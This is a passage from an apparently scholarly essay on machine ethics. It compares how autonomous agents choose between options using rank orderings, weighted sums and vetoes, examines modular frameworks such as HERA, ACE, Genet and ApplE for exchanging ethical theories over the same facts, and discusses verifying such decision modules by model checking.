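In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway.

| Route | What it risks (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damaging itself (1), hitting the runway lights (2) |
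| Turn right | Damaging itself (1), hitting a member of staff (3) |
| Straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

Ethan turns left. In another scenario, it is short of fuel and lands on an empty public road, with violations ranked 4 and 2. It rejects a field with people in it (5 and 2) and a field with power lines (4, 3, 2 and 1). The road and the field with power lines tie on the most serious violation, so Ethan compares the next most serious and chooses the road, where it ranks 2 rather than 3.

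Adding up the ranks would have produced the same choices, so these scenarios don't test the ordering against a sum. The two methods would choose differently if the aircraft could only turn left or go straight on, and turning left also endangered a person. The ranks would then add up to 6 for turning left and 4 for going straight on, so a sum would favour going straight on. Ethan would still turn left, because the worst violation in turning left has rank 3, compared with 4 for going straight on.

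The published program for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse order, presumably by mistake. An agent that applied the ordering to those ranks would drive straight at the manned aircraft.

The ordering also ignores how likely or severe a violation is. If the planner labels a plan as a risk to a manned aircraft, that plan ranks below one that will almost certainly hit a person, even if the risk to the aircraft is tiny. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved only that their agent picks the most ethical plan available according to its beliefs, so it can choose a worse plan if that plan's label is missing.

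### Weighted sums

The third method gives each option $a$ a score $s_i(a)$ for each ethical feature, multiplies it by a weight $w_i$ and picks the option with the highest total:

$$\text{total}(a) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(a).$$

The consequence engines combine how close the human is to danger, how close the robot is to danger and how close the robot is to its goal.

A sum allows for degrees, which Ethan's ordering doesn't, but it also requires a common scale. *Ethics2vec* (2025) points out that ethicists have long discussed values that nobody can measure against each other. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, give the example of a program that scores an injury at −10 and a death at −100, so that ten injuries are as bad as one death. Scoring death at −10,000 only raises the number of injuries to a thousand. An ordering with death at the top avoids this,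 but then no number of injuries can outweigh a death.

The weights can also represent confidence in whole moral theories. In an example from *Accounting for Context* (2026), a robot chooses between two rooms. Utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology scores the left room 0 and the right room 3. The weights depend on the room. Utilitarianism has a weight of 0.2 for the left room and deontology has a weight of 0.4 for the right, so the right room wins by 1.2 to 0.2. The left room would have won if deontology had scored the right room 0.4 instead of 3, and it is hard to say what would make either score correct.

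If an agent chooses actions by a sum that includes a term for the task, a high enough task value can outweigh any rule violation. *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* criticises a related trend in reinforcement learning, in which researchers treat moral good and evil as just more goals for users to specify.

### The same facts and three different actions

Dennis and Fisher's ethical arbiter could use any of these methods to judge the options. Dennis and Fisher are wary of numerical optimisation, which they think makes decisions harder to inspect and verify. But rules can get complicated too, and even GenEth's fairly simple robot study divides the possible comparisons between options into 13 regions.

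Suppose the evidential reasoners give the care robot's options these invented scores:

| Option | Autonomy | Harm prevention | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| Remind the patient | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Notify a nurse | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The facts, the options and the scores are the same in all three of the following cases. With equal weights, the robot accepts the refusal. If it ranks the options by harm prevention first, it notifies a nurse. If it rules out any option that scores −2 for autonomy and then aims to get the dose taken, it reminds the patient.

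Adjusting the weights can't remove the disagreement. Let $w$ be the weight on autonomy and $1-w$ the weight on harm prevention. The totals are then $3w-1$ for accepting, $1-2w$ for reminding and $2-4w$ for notifying. Accepting has the highest total when $w$ is above 3/7, and notifying does when $w$ is below 3/7. Reminding never has the highest total, although many nurses would probably choose it.

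This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer people's values from the choices they approve of. *Ethics2vec* assumes that if a person endorses what a machine does, the machine's strategy is the best one by some weighting of the person's own criteria. A nurse who endorses accepting the refusal would then give autonomy a weight of at least 3/7. But no weights fit a nurse who endorses the reminder.

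Bremner and colleagues compare options on the most important criterion first, but count two options as equal if both reach a threshold for being good enough. If harm prevention comes first and the threshold is +1, reminding and notifying are equal on harm prevention, and the robot chooses the reminder because it scores better on autonomy. If the threshold is +2, the robot notifies a nurse. They acknowledge that their robot's ethical behaviour depends partly on its thresholds.

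The selection method is therefore itself an ethical commitment, and a nurse who had read only the rules about refusals and harm couldn't predict what the robot would do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that different ways of combining people's preferences, such as equal weighting, protecting the worst off and choosing at random, express different priorities. It adds that in high-stakes settings, the choice among these methods may need public participation or institutional approval and shouldn't rest on predictive performance alone.

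A supporter of separation could reply that "harm prevention comes first" is also a rule and belongs in the rule module. That seems right, and some systems partly work this way. HERA, a system surveyed in Dennis and Slavkovik's *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, chooses the action with the highest utility when it follows utilitarianism, but vetoes actions when it follows Kant or the doctrine of double effect, so the theory determines the selection method. The drawback is that the rule module must also supply every weight, threshold and tie-breaker, and the decision module must be able to apply whichever method it receives.

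### When every option is forbidden

Suppose the hospital adopts three strict rules: never go behind the back of a patient who has refused, never pressure such a patient, and never allow avoidable harm. The first rule forbids notifying, the second forbids reminding, and the third forbids accepting the refusal. If each rule works as a veto, the robot has no permitted action left.

For an autonomous weapon, doing nothing means holding fire, which is usually a sensible default, but for the care robot it means accepting the refusal, which the rules also forbid. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out that deciding not to act has a moral dimension too, as the debate about active and passive euthanasia shows. They raise this as an objection to the proposal that machines shouldn't act autonomously where people disagree about what is right.

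Kolker and colleagues object to planners with a hard moral constraint because such a planner may find no permissible policy. One solution is to treat the rules as soft constraints, as Ethan does, and choose the least serious violation. Kolker and colleagues' own method follows the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome. An outcome counts against an option if it violates a moral theory, another option could have avoided the violation, and that other option had been less likely to cause one. The program picks the option with the lowest probability of such an outcome.

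For example, suppose the probability of harm is 0.7 if the robot accepts a patient's refusal, 0.4 if it reminds the patient and 0.1 if it notifies a nurse. Suppose also that only notifying violates the duty to respect the refusal. The probability of an outcome that counts against the action is then 0.7 for accepting, 0.4 for reminding and 1 for notifying, which always violates the duty while the other options never do. The robot reminds the patient because that option has the lowest probability.

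This always produces an answer, though not necessarily a good one. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), which introduced the method, warns that combining incompatible theories can lead to the "worst of both worlds".

The robot could also pass the decision to a person. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that people should be able to require a machine to violate a norm, provided they understand that it will do so and accept liability. Asking a person works for many machines, but the care robot can't ask a nurse for permission without notifying the nurse, so whoever writes the rules would have to authorise an exception in advance.

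### Ties and missing comparisons

If the robot could not accept the refusal, equal weights would leave reminding and notifying tied at 0. Kolker and colleagues exclude random choices, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Many people would accept a coin toss, though, when two patients have equal claims on one robot. Either way, a robot needs a way to break ties. Winfield's robot, for example, sometimes turned from one endangered proxy human to the other and saved neither.

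Bremner and colleagues base their ordering on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. They add two tie-breakers, which depend on how close the human is to danger. If the human is far from it, the robot prefers to reach the point of interception early. If the human is close to it, the robot prefers a short walk, because it might fall over.

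The robot intercepted the human much closer to the hazard after the researchers added tie-breakers and reduced the distance within which a location counted as dangerous from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. In the original trial, the robot chose the interception point that was safer for itself. The shorter distance made two interception points safe enough for both the human and the robot, so the robot used the waiting-time tie-breaker to choose between them. It also met the human more reliably, because it had time to spare.

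Sometimes options are not equal, but the rules provide no way to compare them. The Ethan prototype gives each phase of flight its own ranking. If two phases overlapped, one ranking might cover damage to property and the other harm to animals, with nothing to connect the two rankings. Preferences can also run in a circle, with $a$ better than $b$, $b$ better than $c$ and $c$ better than $a$. In that case, Bremner and colleagues' software selects no option. It would also reject a contradictory principle like the one GenEth learned for cars.

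### When time is short

A committee that consults an ethical adviser can wait several minutes for an answer, while a robot trying to stop somebody from falling has seconds at most. Vetoes have an advantage when time is short because the machine can check one action without assessing the others, whereas it has to assess all of them to find the best one by an ordering or a sum.

Bremner and colleagues save time by considering only a few options and reassessing them about once a second. That was plenty for their robots, which walked at 2 and 4 centimetres per second, but a person walking at a normal pace would cover more than a metre between updates.

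The care robot has two hours to act, and its main difficulty is that some choices rule out others. If it reminds the patient now, it can still notify a nurse at 12:30, but it can't take back a notification. Scoring the three actions separately doesn't account for this. The best plan might be to remind the patient now and notify a nurse later if the dose is still in the dispenser.

Kolker and colleagues evaluate sequences of actions. In their example, Hal has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours, while his neighbour Carla has some at home. Hal has a 60% chance of dying during each hour he waits. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. With each death scored at −10, stealing immediately has an expected score of −5. Waiting an hour and then stealing scores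 $0.6 \times (-10) + 0.4 \times (-5) = -8$, and waiting for both hours scores −8.4. Waiting keeps the option of stealing open, but in this case the risk to Hal from the delay outweighs that benefit. A strict duty not to steal would still require Hal to wait.

### Asking for other options

A better list of options may help more than a better selection method. Suppose the care robot could bring the pill with breakfast, as the patient would prefer, and this scored +1 for autonomy and +2 for harm prevention. This option would win with equal weights. It would also win if harm prevention came first, because it would tie with notifying on harm prevention and beat it on autonomy. It would pass the veto too, and the patient would probably be most likely to take the dose this way.

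To find better options, the decision module has to detect that the existing ones aren't good enough. In Bremner and colleagues' system, the robot's ordinary controller proposes destinations. If the simulation predicts that the human will end up too close to danger whichever the robot chooses, the ethical decision module calls a planner. The planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human, the simulation assesses them, and the module chooses from the longer list.

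The researchers demonstrated this with two Nao robots, one of which played the human and walked towards a dangerous object. The other left its own task, intercepted the "human" and then resumed the task. When the "human" had ordered it to go to the dangerous object, it still intercepted first and obeyed afterwards. The paper reports one representative trial for each setting. The planner relied on a method written for this scene, which the researchers say doesn't generalise well.

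Ethical reasoning can also start an action when nobody has proposed one. Dennis and Fisher describe how a later governor from Arkin's group monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can make facial expressions hard to control, so caregivers may miss what a patient is feeling. The governor checks for cues such as raised voices, then uses its rules to select a helpful remark or gesture.

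Somebody still has to decide what counts as good enough. If no score may be below 0, all three of the care robot's original options fail and it looks for others. If scores as low as −1 are allowed, the reminder passes and the robot never considers breakfast. The search also needs a limit, because sometimes no option is good enough.

### Five agents in a rescue simulation

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) compares five agents that used the same planning software but different methods of deciding when to depart from an assigned task. Each agent drove a rescue vehicle across a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. A user assigned it one victim, but it could also make a detour for another within five cells. The vehicle could carry two victims and had to pick up each one within 45 units of time. Entering a hazard zone violated a norm.

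Three of the agents considered detours, using the utility function

$$U = 100 \cdot \text{rescued} + 50 \cdot \text{carrying} - 100 \cdot \text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}.$$

The researchers ran every agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. In one, entering a hazard cell took six units of time instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still violated the norm. The table gives the results without the time penalty.

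| Agent | Makes a detour if | Avoids hazard zones | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Never | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Utility rises | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Never | Yes | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Utility rises and the norm allows it | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | The same, and it can still save the assigned victim | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 victims per scenario, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, and neither ever entered a hazard zone. When crossing hazards carried a time penalty, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, while the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81%. Avoiding hazards helped with the task here only because they were slow to cross.

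Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision making, and that the dutiful agent has the best overall balance. The results show that the selection method makes a large difference when the agents and scenarios are otherwise the same, but they are weaker evidence about the moral theories. The utilitarian agent compares its current state with the state just after it picks up another victim, so it gains 50 points for the pickup and doesn't count the assigned victim's death if that comes later. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would often refuse the same detours as the dutiful agent. The dutiful agent is also limited to one extra rescue per mission, which may explain some of its advantage.

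Following the norm also reduced the number of rescues. Without the time penalty, the amoral agent saved the assigned victim in all 1,000 scenarios, so a rescue was always possible for an agent that would cross hazard zones. The deontic agent failed in about 189 of them. Some of those failures may be due to its simple way of avoiding hazards, since it replaces one move at a time and doesn't plan a new route. But a rescue service would probably want to know how many victims weren't saved because of a rule about where the vehicle may drive. A count of norm violations leaves this out, because it treats all of these failed rescues as perfect compliance.

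## Exchanging ethical theories over the same facts

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues could compare ways of deciding because they kept everything else the same. Supporters of separation hope to compare whole ethical theories in the same way. Developers would describe a situation once, then apply utilitarianism, Kant's ethics or a professional code to it without writing a new program each time. Several groups have built systems to do this, and the systems differ considerably in what they treat as part of the situation and what they treat as part of the theory.

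### Four models, two of them without ethics

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, criticize some earlier programs in which the programmer simply stated that a certain action ends in intentional killing. This means the programmer has already done the moral reasoning, and a new dilemma needs a new program even if it closely resembles an old one. Berreby and colleagues instead divide the reasoning among four models.

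| Model | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Action model, $A$ | The actions performed, the starting situation, and which events can happen under which conditions | What happens, and what is true, at each moment |
| Causal model, $C$ | The output of $A$ and the same description of events | Which events and facts each event brought about |
| Model of the Good, $G$ | A list of values or rights, and how events relate to them | Events assessed as good or bad |
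| Model of the Right, $R$ | The output of $C$, any duties, and the output of $G$ if the theory needs it | Actions assessed as permissible or impermissible |

The last two models follow a distinction from moral philosophy. A theory of the Good specifies what is valuable, and a theory of the Right specifies what people ought to do. Two utilitarians can agree that people ought to produce as much good as possible and still disagree about whether the good is happiness or respect for rights.

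The action and causal models are meant to contain no ethics at all. Together the four models form the framework $F = \langle A, C, G, R \rangle$. If $X$ is the set of actions performed, the permissible ones are

$$\text{Permissible}(F, X) = \{\alpha \in X : A, C, G, R \models \text{permissible}(\alpha)\},$$

where $\models$ means that the statement after it follows from the models before it. Berreby and colleagues leave open what the agent then does with this set.

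The models consist of mostly short rules in answer set programming. One rule in the causal model makes an event a consequence of an action if the action brings about a precondition of the event and the event later happens. Consequences of consequences also count. In the model of the Good, the weight of each effect on people is the number of people affected, multiplied by a weight for their group and a weight for the value or right at stake. An event's weight is the total weight of its good effects minus that of its bad ones. Act utilitarianism then needs only two rules. An action is impermissible if another available action has a higher total weight, and all other actions are permissible.

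None of these rules mentions doctors, trolleys or robots, which is why developers can apply them to a new situation.

### One medical dilemma and eight principles

Berreby and colleagues demonstrate the framework with the example of a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a disease that is very hard to live with. The numbers are for 100 patients.

| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged | Cured minus died |
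|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Thirty of the 50 patients cured by Gamma recover only because they receive organs from the 30 who died.

The doctor at first believes that the Good consists in being helpful. Curing a patient is helpful, killing one is the opposite, and leaving one unchanged is neither. The same eight principles are then run again with a different theory of the Good, respect for the right to life.

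| Principle | Permitted if the Good is helpfulness | Permitted if the Good is the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | All three | All three |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits must at least equal costs | Beta, Gamma | All three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | All three | All three |
| A code that forbids killing | None | None |
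| Kant's ban on using people merely as means | None | None |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

With helpfulness as the Good, act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, which has the best balance of cures and deaths. Double effect excludes Gamma because the deaths are the means to 30 of the cures, and Alpha because its harm outweighs its benefit. Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha, because all three treatments fall under one rule, "give uncertain cures", and that rule does more good than harm overall.

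Exchanging the theory of the Good required three new statements and no changes to the action or causal models. This is the best demonstration of reuse in any of these systems. The exchange switches the act utilitarian's choice from Gamma to Alpha, but it does so through an odd feature of the paper's rule for rights, which counts any event as good if it involves people and doesn't violate the right. The 65 patients whom Alpha leaves ill therefore count as much as 65 cures, and the totals become $15 + 65 - 20 = 60$ for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. Somebody who cares about the right to life could easily reject this way of counting.

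The rule for Kant's principle forbids any action that has an effect on people other than the one it aims at, and it counts patients whom a treatment leaves unchanged as affected. It would therefore forbid a harmless treatment that cured 99 of 100 patients and did nothing for the other. Kant's ban on using people merely as means is much narrower. Berreby and colleagues say their translation of these principles into logic is only one of many possible, so a developer who installs the Kantian rule is also choosing a particular interpretation of Kant.

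Exchanging the theory can also cause problems in the decision module. Berreby and colleagues distinguish theories in which each action is compared with the alternatives from theories in which each action is evaluated by itself. Act utilitarianism is of the first kind, so it always permits at least one action. The code against killing is of the second kind, and it forbids every treatment in the example, which does not include the option of giving no treatment. A decision module written for a utilitarian machine might have no way to handle an empty set of permitted actions.

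The modules must also use the same names. In the printed code, the rule for double effect refers to the test of benefits against costs by a name that no other rule uses. The code would raise no error, but this condition would never exclude anything, because answer set programming treats whatever it can't derive as false. Alpha would then pass double effect under helpfulness. The published results show Alpha failing, so the program that produced them presumably had the right name.

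### Which causes count

Berreby and colleagues expected other researchers to try different definitions of cause, but described the part that simulates events as "unique and unvarying". Their group later changed that part. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), named after action, causality and ethics, extends the design to several agents who act at the same time. It assesses plans as well as single actions, and specifies what extra domain information each ethical principle needs.

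ACE can also represent omissions precisely. Suppose the care robot and a night nurse could each have reminded the patient, and neither did. A simulation that handles only one agent and one action at a time has no good way to represent that both failed to act.

Applying most ethical theories requires establishing what an agent caused. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022), which uses ACE, describes two shortcuts that other systems take. One is to write the result into the action, so that pulling the lever in the trolley problem has somebody's death as a built-in effect. Pulling the lever then looks no different from shooting the person. The other is to compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots the person on the side track before the trolley arrives, this method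 attributes the death to whoever pulled the lever.

Sarmiento and colleagues also consider harms with more than one sufficient cause. Two factories, one making loudspeakers and the other life-saving medicines, discharge waste into a lake that supplies a village. Either discharge alone would make the water untreatable. If both factories discharge at once, the village would have lost its water even if only one of them had discharged, so by a test of whether the harm would have happened anyway, neither factory is a cause. Under Sarmiento and colleagues' definition, both are causes, or only the speaker factory if its waste arrives first.

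HERA, a software library for robots, uses the test that clears both. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) applies it to an overloaded boat that will sink with all four people unless the crew throws the biggest one into the sea. That person would drown in any case, so HERA doesn't count the crew's action as a cause of the death. Two systems could therefore apply the same ethical principle to the same events and still give different answers about who caused what. Sarmiento and colleagues intend their definition to be factual and independent of policy choices, which would keep ethics out of the causal model. But they acknowledge that no theory of causation is widely accepted. A developer who moves a principle from one system to another has to check which definition of causation it relied on.

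### How much of the ethics each design can replace

HERA applies several principles to one causal model. In the example closest to the care robot, a robot tries to motivate the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails. Mr Smith believes this, exercises and becomes healthy. The model assigns a value of −1 to his false belief, +5 to good health and −5 to poor health.

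Utilitarianism requires the lie because the benefit to his health outweighs the harm of the false belief. Double effect forbids it because the false belief is the means to his health. HERA's third principle, named after the economist Pareto, rules out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It permits both lying and not lying, since lying is better for his health and not lying avoids the false belief.

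In HERA, the causal model includes the values and the robot's intentions. HERA can therefore exchange theories of the Right over the same model, but changing the theory of the Good means changing the model itself. Lindner and colleagues mention that somebody who considers lying wrong in itself can give the act of lying a value of −1. That person would have to edit the model of Mr Smith's case and every other model in which somebody lies.

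New principles can also require a new kind of model. Lindner and colleagues noted that their models don't represent the people affected, as some principles require. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) added Kant's principle to HERA, along with terms for treating somebody as a means or as an end. University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Part II* lists separate HERA tutorials for utility-based and Kantian models.

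By contrast, Genet, the three-layer design from *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, stores a theory in a file that contains nothing about any situation. The file specifies whom the machine acts for, which beings count morally, whether actions are judged by their consequences, and a list of principles. The theory determines how users can change this list. A utilitarian, whose principles are five human needs, may delete one, such as love, but can't add any. A follower of the ten commandments may add principles but not delete them, and a Kantian can't change the list at all.

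The files are small because they leave out most of the reasoning needed to apply a theory. The file for Kantianism contains the labels "universallyWillable" and "mereMeans", but no method for telling whether either applies to an action. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* presents arguments worked out by hand, including for the case of Mia, an alcoholic who is drunk and asks her care robot for another drink.

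| Theory | What the robot should do | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism, on Mia's behalf | Refuse | The drink harms her health, and her request carries no weight because she is too drunk |
| Utilitarianism | Refuse | The same, as nobody else is involved |
| Kantianism | Serve the drink | Refusing uses Mia as a means to the robot's goal of healing her |
| Ten commandments | Either | They don't mention drunkenness or following orders |

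The Kantian argument is very debatable. Another Kantian might reply that Mia is in no state to exercise the rational autonomy that Kant wanted people to respect. Both Kantians could use the same file, so most of their disagreement would have to be in the program that reads it.

ApplE (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations that programs can query. It has one module for ethical theory and another for the context of an event, such as the people involved, their roles and intentions, the time and place, and how severe and lasting the consequences are. Its vocabulary for context is much richer than those of the other designs. Aijaz and colleagues took many of its terms from existing ontologies.

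Their main example is a doctor who prescribed thirty tablets of a powerful opioid to a teenager after dental surgery. The doctor meant well and wanted to spare the patient repeated visits, but the prescription broke policy and the patient became addicted. ApplE classifies the action as wrong if

$$\text{severity} \times \text{utility} \times \text{duration} + \text{intention} + \text{violated} + \text{upheld} < 0,$$

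where the last two terms are scores for the ethical principles that the action violates and upholds. This formula combines consequences, intentions and principles in fixed proportions. Nobody can switch ApplE to utilitarianism or Kant without rewriting it, although the ontology has an entry for each major type of theory.

The printed rule has other problems. It evaluates only one consequence, one violated principle and one upheld principle at a time, so it never weighs the pain relief against the addiction. It also doesn't check that the person whose intention it scores is the one who acted. That makes no difference with a single doctor in the database, but with many cases someone else's bad intention could count against the doctor.

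Aijaz and colleagues checked ApplE with software that looks for contradictions and common design errors, and found none. They also asked it a list of questions, such as who prescribed the drug and which principles the doctor violated, and got the expected answers. These tests show that the ontology is consistent and returns what people have entered, but not whether ethicists would agree with its verdicts. In two further cases, ApplE classified a company's programme for hiring autistic people as right and deforestation in India's Western Ghats as morally grey. The rule for grey cases requires good and bad to balance exactly and the intention to be neutral, which Aijaz and colleagues suspect is too rigid.

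### The same theory over different facts

A design with separate parts also lets the facts change while the theory stays fixed. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) use this in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* to let an artificial agent judge other agents as well as itself, for instance to decide whether to cooperate with them.

The judgement process has four steps. The agent first forms its desires and its beliefs about the situation. It then works out which actions are possible and which it desires. Next, it identifies the moral actions using moral values and rules, such as a rule that generosity towards the poor is moral. Finally, it uses ethical principles to reconcile what is possible, desired and moral, and a ranking of these principles to select the rightful action.

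In the example, Robin Hood wants to court Marian and steal from the rich. He believes that Paul is poor and Peter is rich. His top principle favours actions that are possible, moral and desired, but no action is all three. His second principle favours giving to Paul, so that is the rightful action.

Little John has given something to Peter. If Robin Hood knows only this, he judges Little John unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin Hood's program replaces its own beliefs with these but keeps its own theory, it judges the same gift ethical. The program can do this only because it stores beliefs separately from values and principles. It can also substitute Little John's moral rules, his ranking of principles, or everything at once.

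The judgement is crude because the program classes an action as ethical only if it is exactly what Robin Hood would have done, including who receives the gift. If Little John had waited, that would have been unethical too. In real use, an agent would also need to find out what the other agent believes, a problem Cointe and colleagues set aside.

A change in the facts can matter under one theory but not under another. Lindner and colleagues imagine a robot that can either bake a cake or kill three people and doesn't know whether people regard cakes and deaths as good or bad. It considers all four combinations equally likely. Then it sees somebody praise a cake. Under double effect, its confidence that baking is permissible rises from 50% to 80%. Under utilitarianism, its confidence stays at 50%, because killing might still be the better option, and reaches 80% only after the robot sees somebody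 condemn a death.

### What developers have reused

There is fairly good evidence that theories can be reused within one system. The medical example combines two theories of the Good with eight principles, and all 16 combinations use the same action and causal models. There is much less evidence that other people have reused the theories.

HERA has the best record of reuse. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes Juno, which reimplements HERA's approach in a different framework for programming agents. Juno's developers used it for the smart home that wouldn't turn on the lights for an evacuation. They kept HERA's formal definitions but wrote new software and a new model of the house, including common-sense relations such as the fact that turning on the lights causes them to be on. The HERA library is available in Python and Prolog, and *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments*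 adds a component, developed by HERA's own research group, that explains its verdicts.

The four-model framework has also developed mostly within one group. Sarmiento and colleagues describe ACE as continuing a series of papers begun in 2015, and Bourgne (2023), in *Éthique et causalité*, still presented it to other researchers. Its examples now include trolleys, medicine and pollution. But the work after 2017 replaced the simulation of events and the definition of cause, the two parts that contain no ethics and that every theory was supposed to share.

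Genet's files and ApplE are both public, but neither paper reports that anyone else has used them. One of the quality measures Aijaz and colleagues adopted is how widely an ontology is used, but on that measure they say only that ApplE is among the first of its kind.

Researchers seem to reuse the idea of an ethical theory, and sometimes its definition, but rarely the code. Perhaps the most telling evidence is how often they have written the same theory from scratch. Sarmiento and colleagues' review lists four groups that formalised the doctrine of double effect between 2015 and 2018.

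One likely reason is that the theory is much shorter than the description of the situation. Act utilitarianism adds two rules to the shared method of weighing, while the description of the three treatments takes about 25 statements, and somebody has to write a new description for every new situation. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises this as an important concern about HERA, since people must build its causal models in advance and the agent can't revise them when circumstances change. HERA's method for learning from praise and blame updates the values in a model but not its causes.

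Real situations would need far longer descriptions. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of an agent that must decide whether to make a vaccine compulsory. The conflict is mainly between personal liberty and collective safety, but it changes if many people turn out to be allergic to the vaccine, and again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. A hospital that reused the care robot's theory for a vaccination programme would avoid writing a few rules, but it would still have to describe all of these facts.

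### Who chooses the theory

When ethical theories disagree, somebody has to decide which one the machine should follow. Tolmeijer and colleagues put systems that combine theories without specifying a hierarchy among them in a separate category.

A vote among the theories isn't neutral, because its result depends on the choice of the Good, which the vote doesn't cover. In the medical example, with helpfulness as the Good, three of the eight principles permit Alpha, four permit Beta and four permit Gamma. With the right to life as the Good, six permit Alpha, four permit Beta and three permit Gamma. The result also depends on which principles are included. Five of the eight are consequentialist, and a programmer could change the outcome by adding two more Kantian principles.

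Cointe and colleagues rank the principles instead. In one of their examples, a killer asks an agent where the intended victim is hiding. The agent can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Telling the truth and refusing both satisfy its most important principle, double effect, but only refusing satisfies the next one, avoiding whatever a moral rule forbids, so the agent refuses. Ranking the principles produces clear answers like this one, but someone has to choose the order.

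Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could hesitate when its ethical theories disagree and ask people what they think is right. They also suggest giving different robots different moral personalities. Asking people seems the better use of several theories, at least when there is time, because disagreement shows which cases need a person's attention. If the theories agree, the action is probably acceptable to more people.

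With Genet, the user or business chooses the ethical theory, and the machine reasons on that party's behalf so that a person or organisation remains responsible. Who counts as the user is therefore very important. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* describes a smart home that detects domestic abuse. The home may call the police if it acts for the family, but it may decide to protect the abusive husband and not call if it acts for him. The manufacturer also determines what the robot does when the chosen theory gives no answer, as happens with the ten commandments in Mia's case.

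Aijaz and colleagues mention that a learning system might one day select the theory automatically. The choice would then depend on the examples somebody used to train the system, and it would be harder to find out who had made the choice.

Making an ethical theory easy to replace also makes it easy to install a bad one, but Genet's designers worry mostly about users who switch theories whenever another one suits them better. They point out that changing a single setting, which controls whether consequences determine the decision, can lead to four more deaths in the trolley problem. They therefore rule out changes while the machine is running, treat every later change as a new theory, and recommend that developers make it hard to switch.

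## What can be verified when the parts are separate

Whenever a hospital changes the care robot's ethical theory, or even a single rule, somebody has to check that the robot still behaves as intended. Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes whether a system follows its specification, from validation, which establishes whether the specification is the right one. Verification could show that the care robot always puts harm prevention first, as its rules require, but only validation could show that it should do so on this ward.

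*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, by Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, applies this distinction to machine ethics. Nobody can simply prove that a machine always does the right thing, because people disagree about what that is. Dennis and Fisher suggest proving that the program always picks the least bad option according to its own ethical theory, which is verification. They also suggest checking that it gives the right answer in particular scenarios, which is closer to validation.

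These checks are needed even when the people affected can read the rules and approve them. In Dennis and Fisher's example, the smart home wouldn't turn on the lights for an evacuation at night. Its model assigns −1 to the lights being on and +10 to people being safe, so the total is positive. But people can see only because the lights are on, and they can leave only because they can see. A bad consequence is therefore the means to a good one, which double effect forbids. Every entry in the model looked sensible, and even the developers hadn't foreseen the result.

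They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect. The paper's simplified model would need another correction, because double effect also requires at least one intended consequence to be good. The model lists only two intended consequences, that the lights are on and that people leave the house, and gives neither a positive value. Anyone asked to approve the model would have to notice the missing value too.

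### Running the decision module on every combination of facts

The main benefit of separating the parts is that it makes verification easier. If a single program turned camera images directly into actions, nobody could test it on every possible image. Even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, there are $2^{100}$ possibilities, or about $10^{30}$. A separate decision module that receives four true-or-false facts has only 16 possible inputs.

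Model checking automatically determines whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a modelled system. For Dennis's path-following robot, the checker gives the decision maker each of the four combinations of path and obstacle and confirms that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. It cannot confirm that the robot actually stops, because the brakes are outside the model.

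For the care robot, the procedure would be:

1. List the facts that the decision module can receive, here "refused" and "harm is close".
2. Replace the rest of the robot with a stand-in that can supply any combination of these facts.
3. Run the module on one combination, go back, and run it on the next until none is left.
4. Check the property in every state the module reaches.

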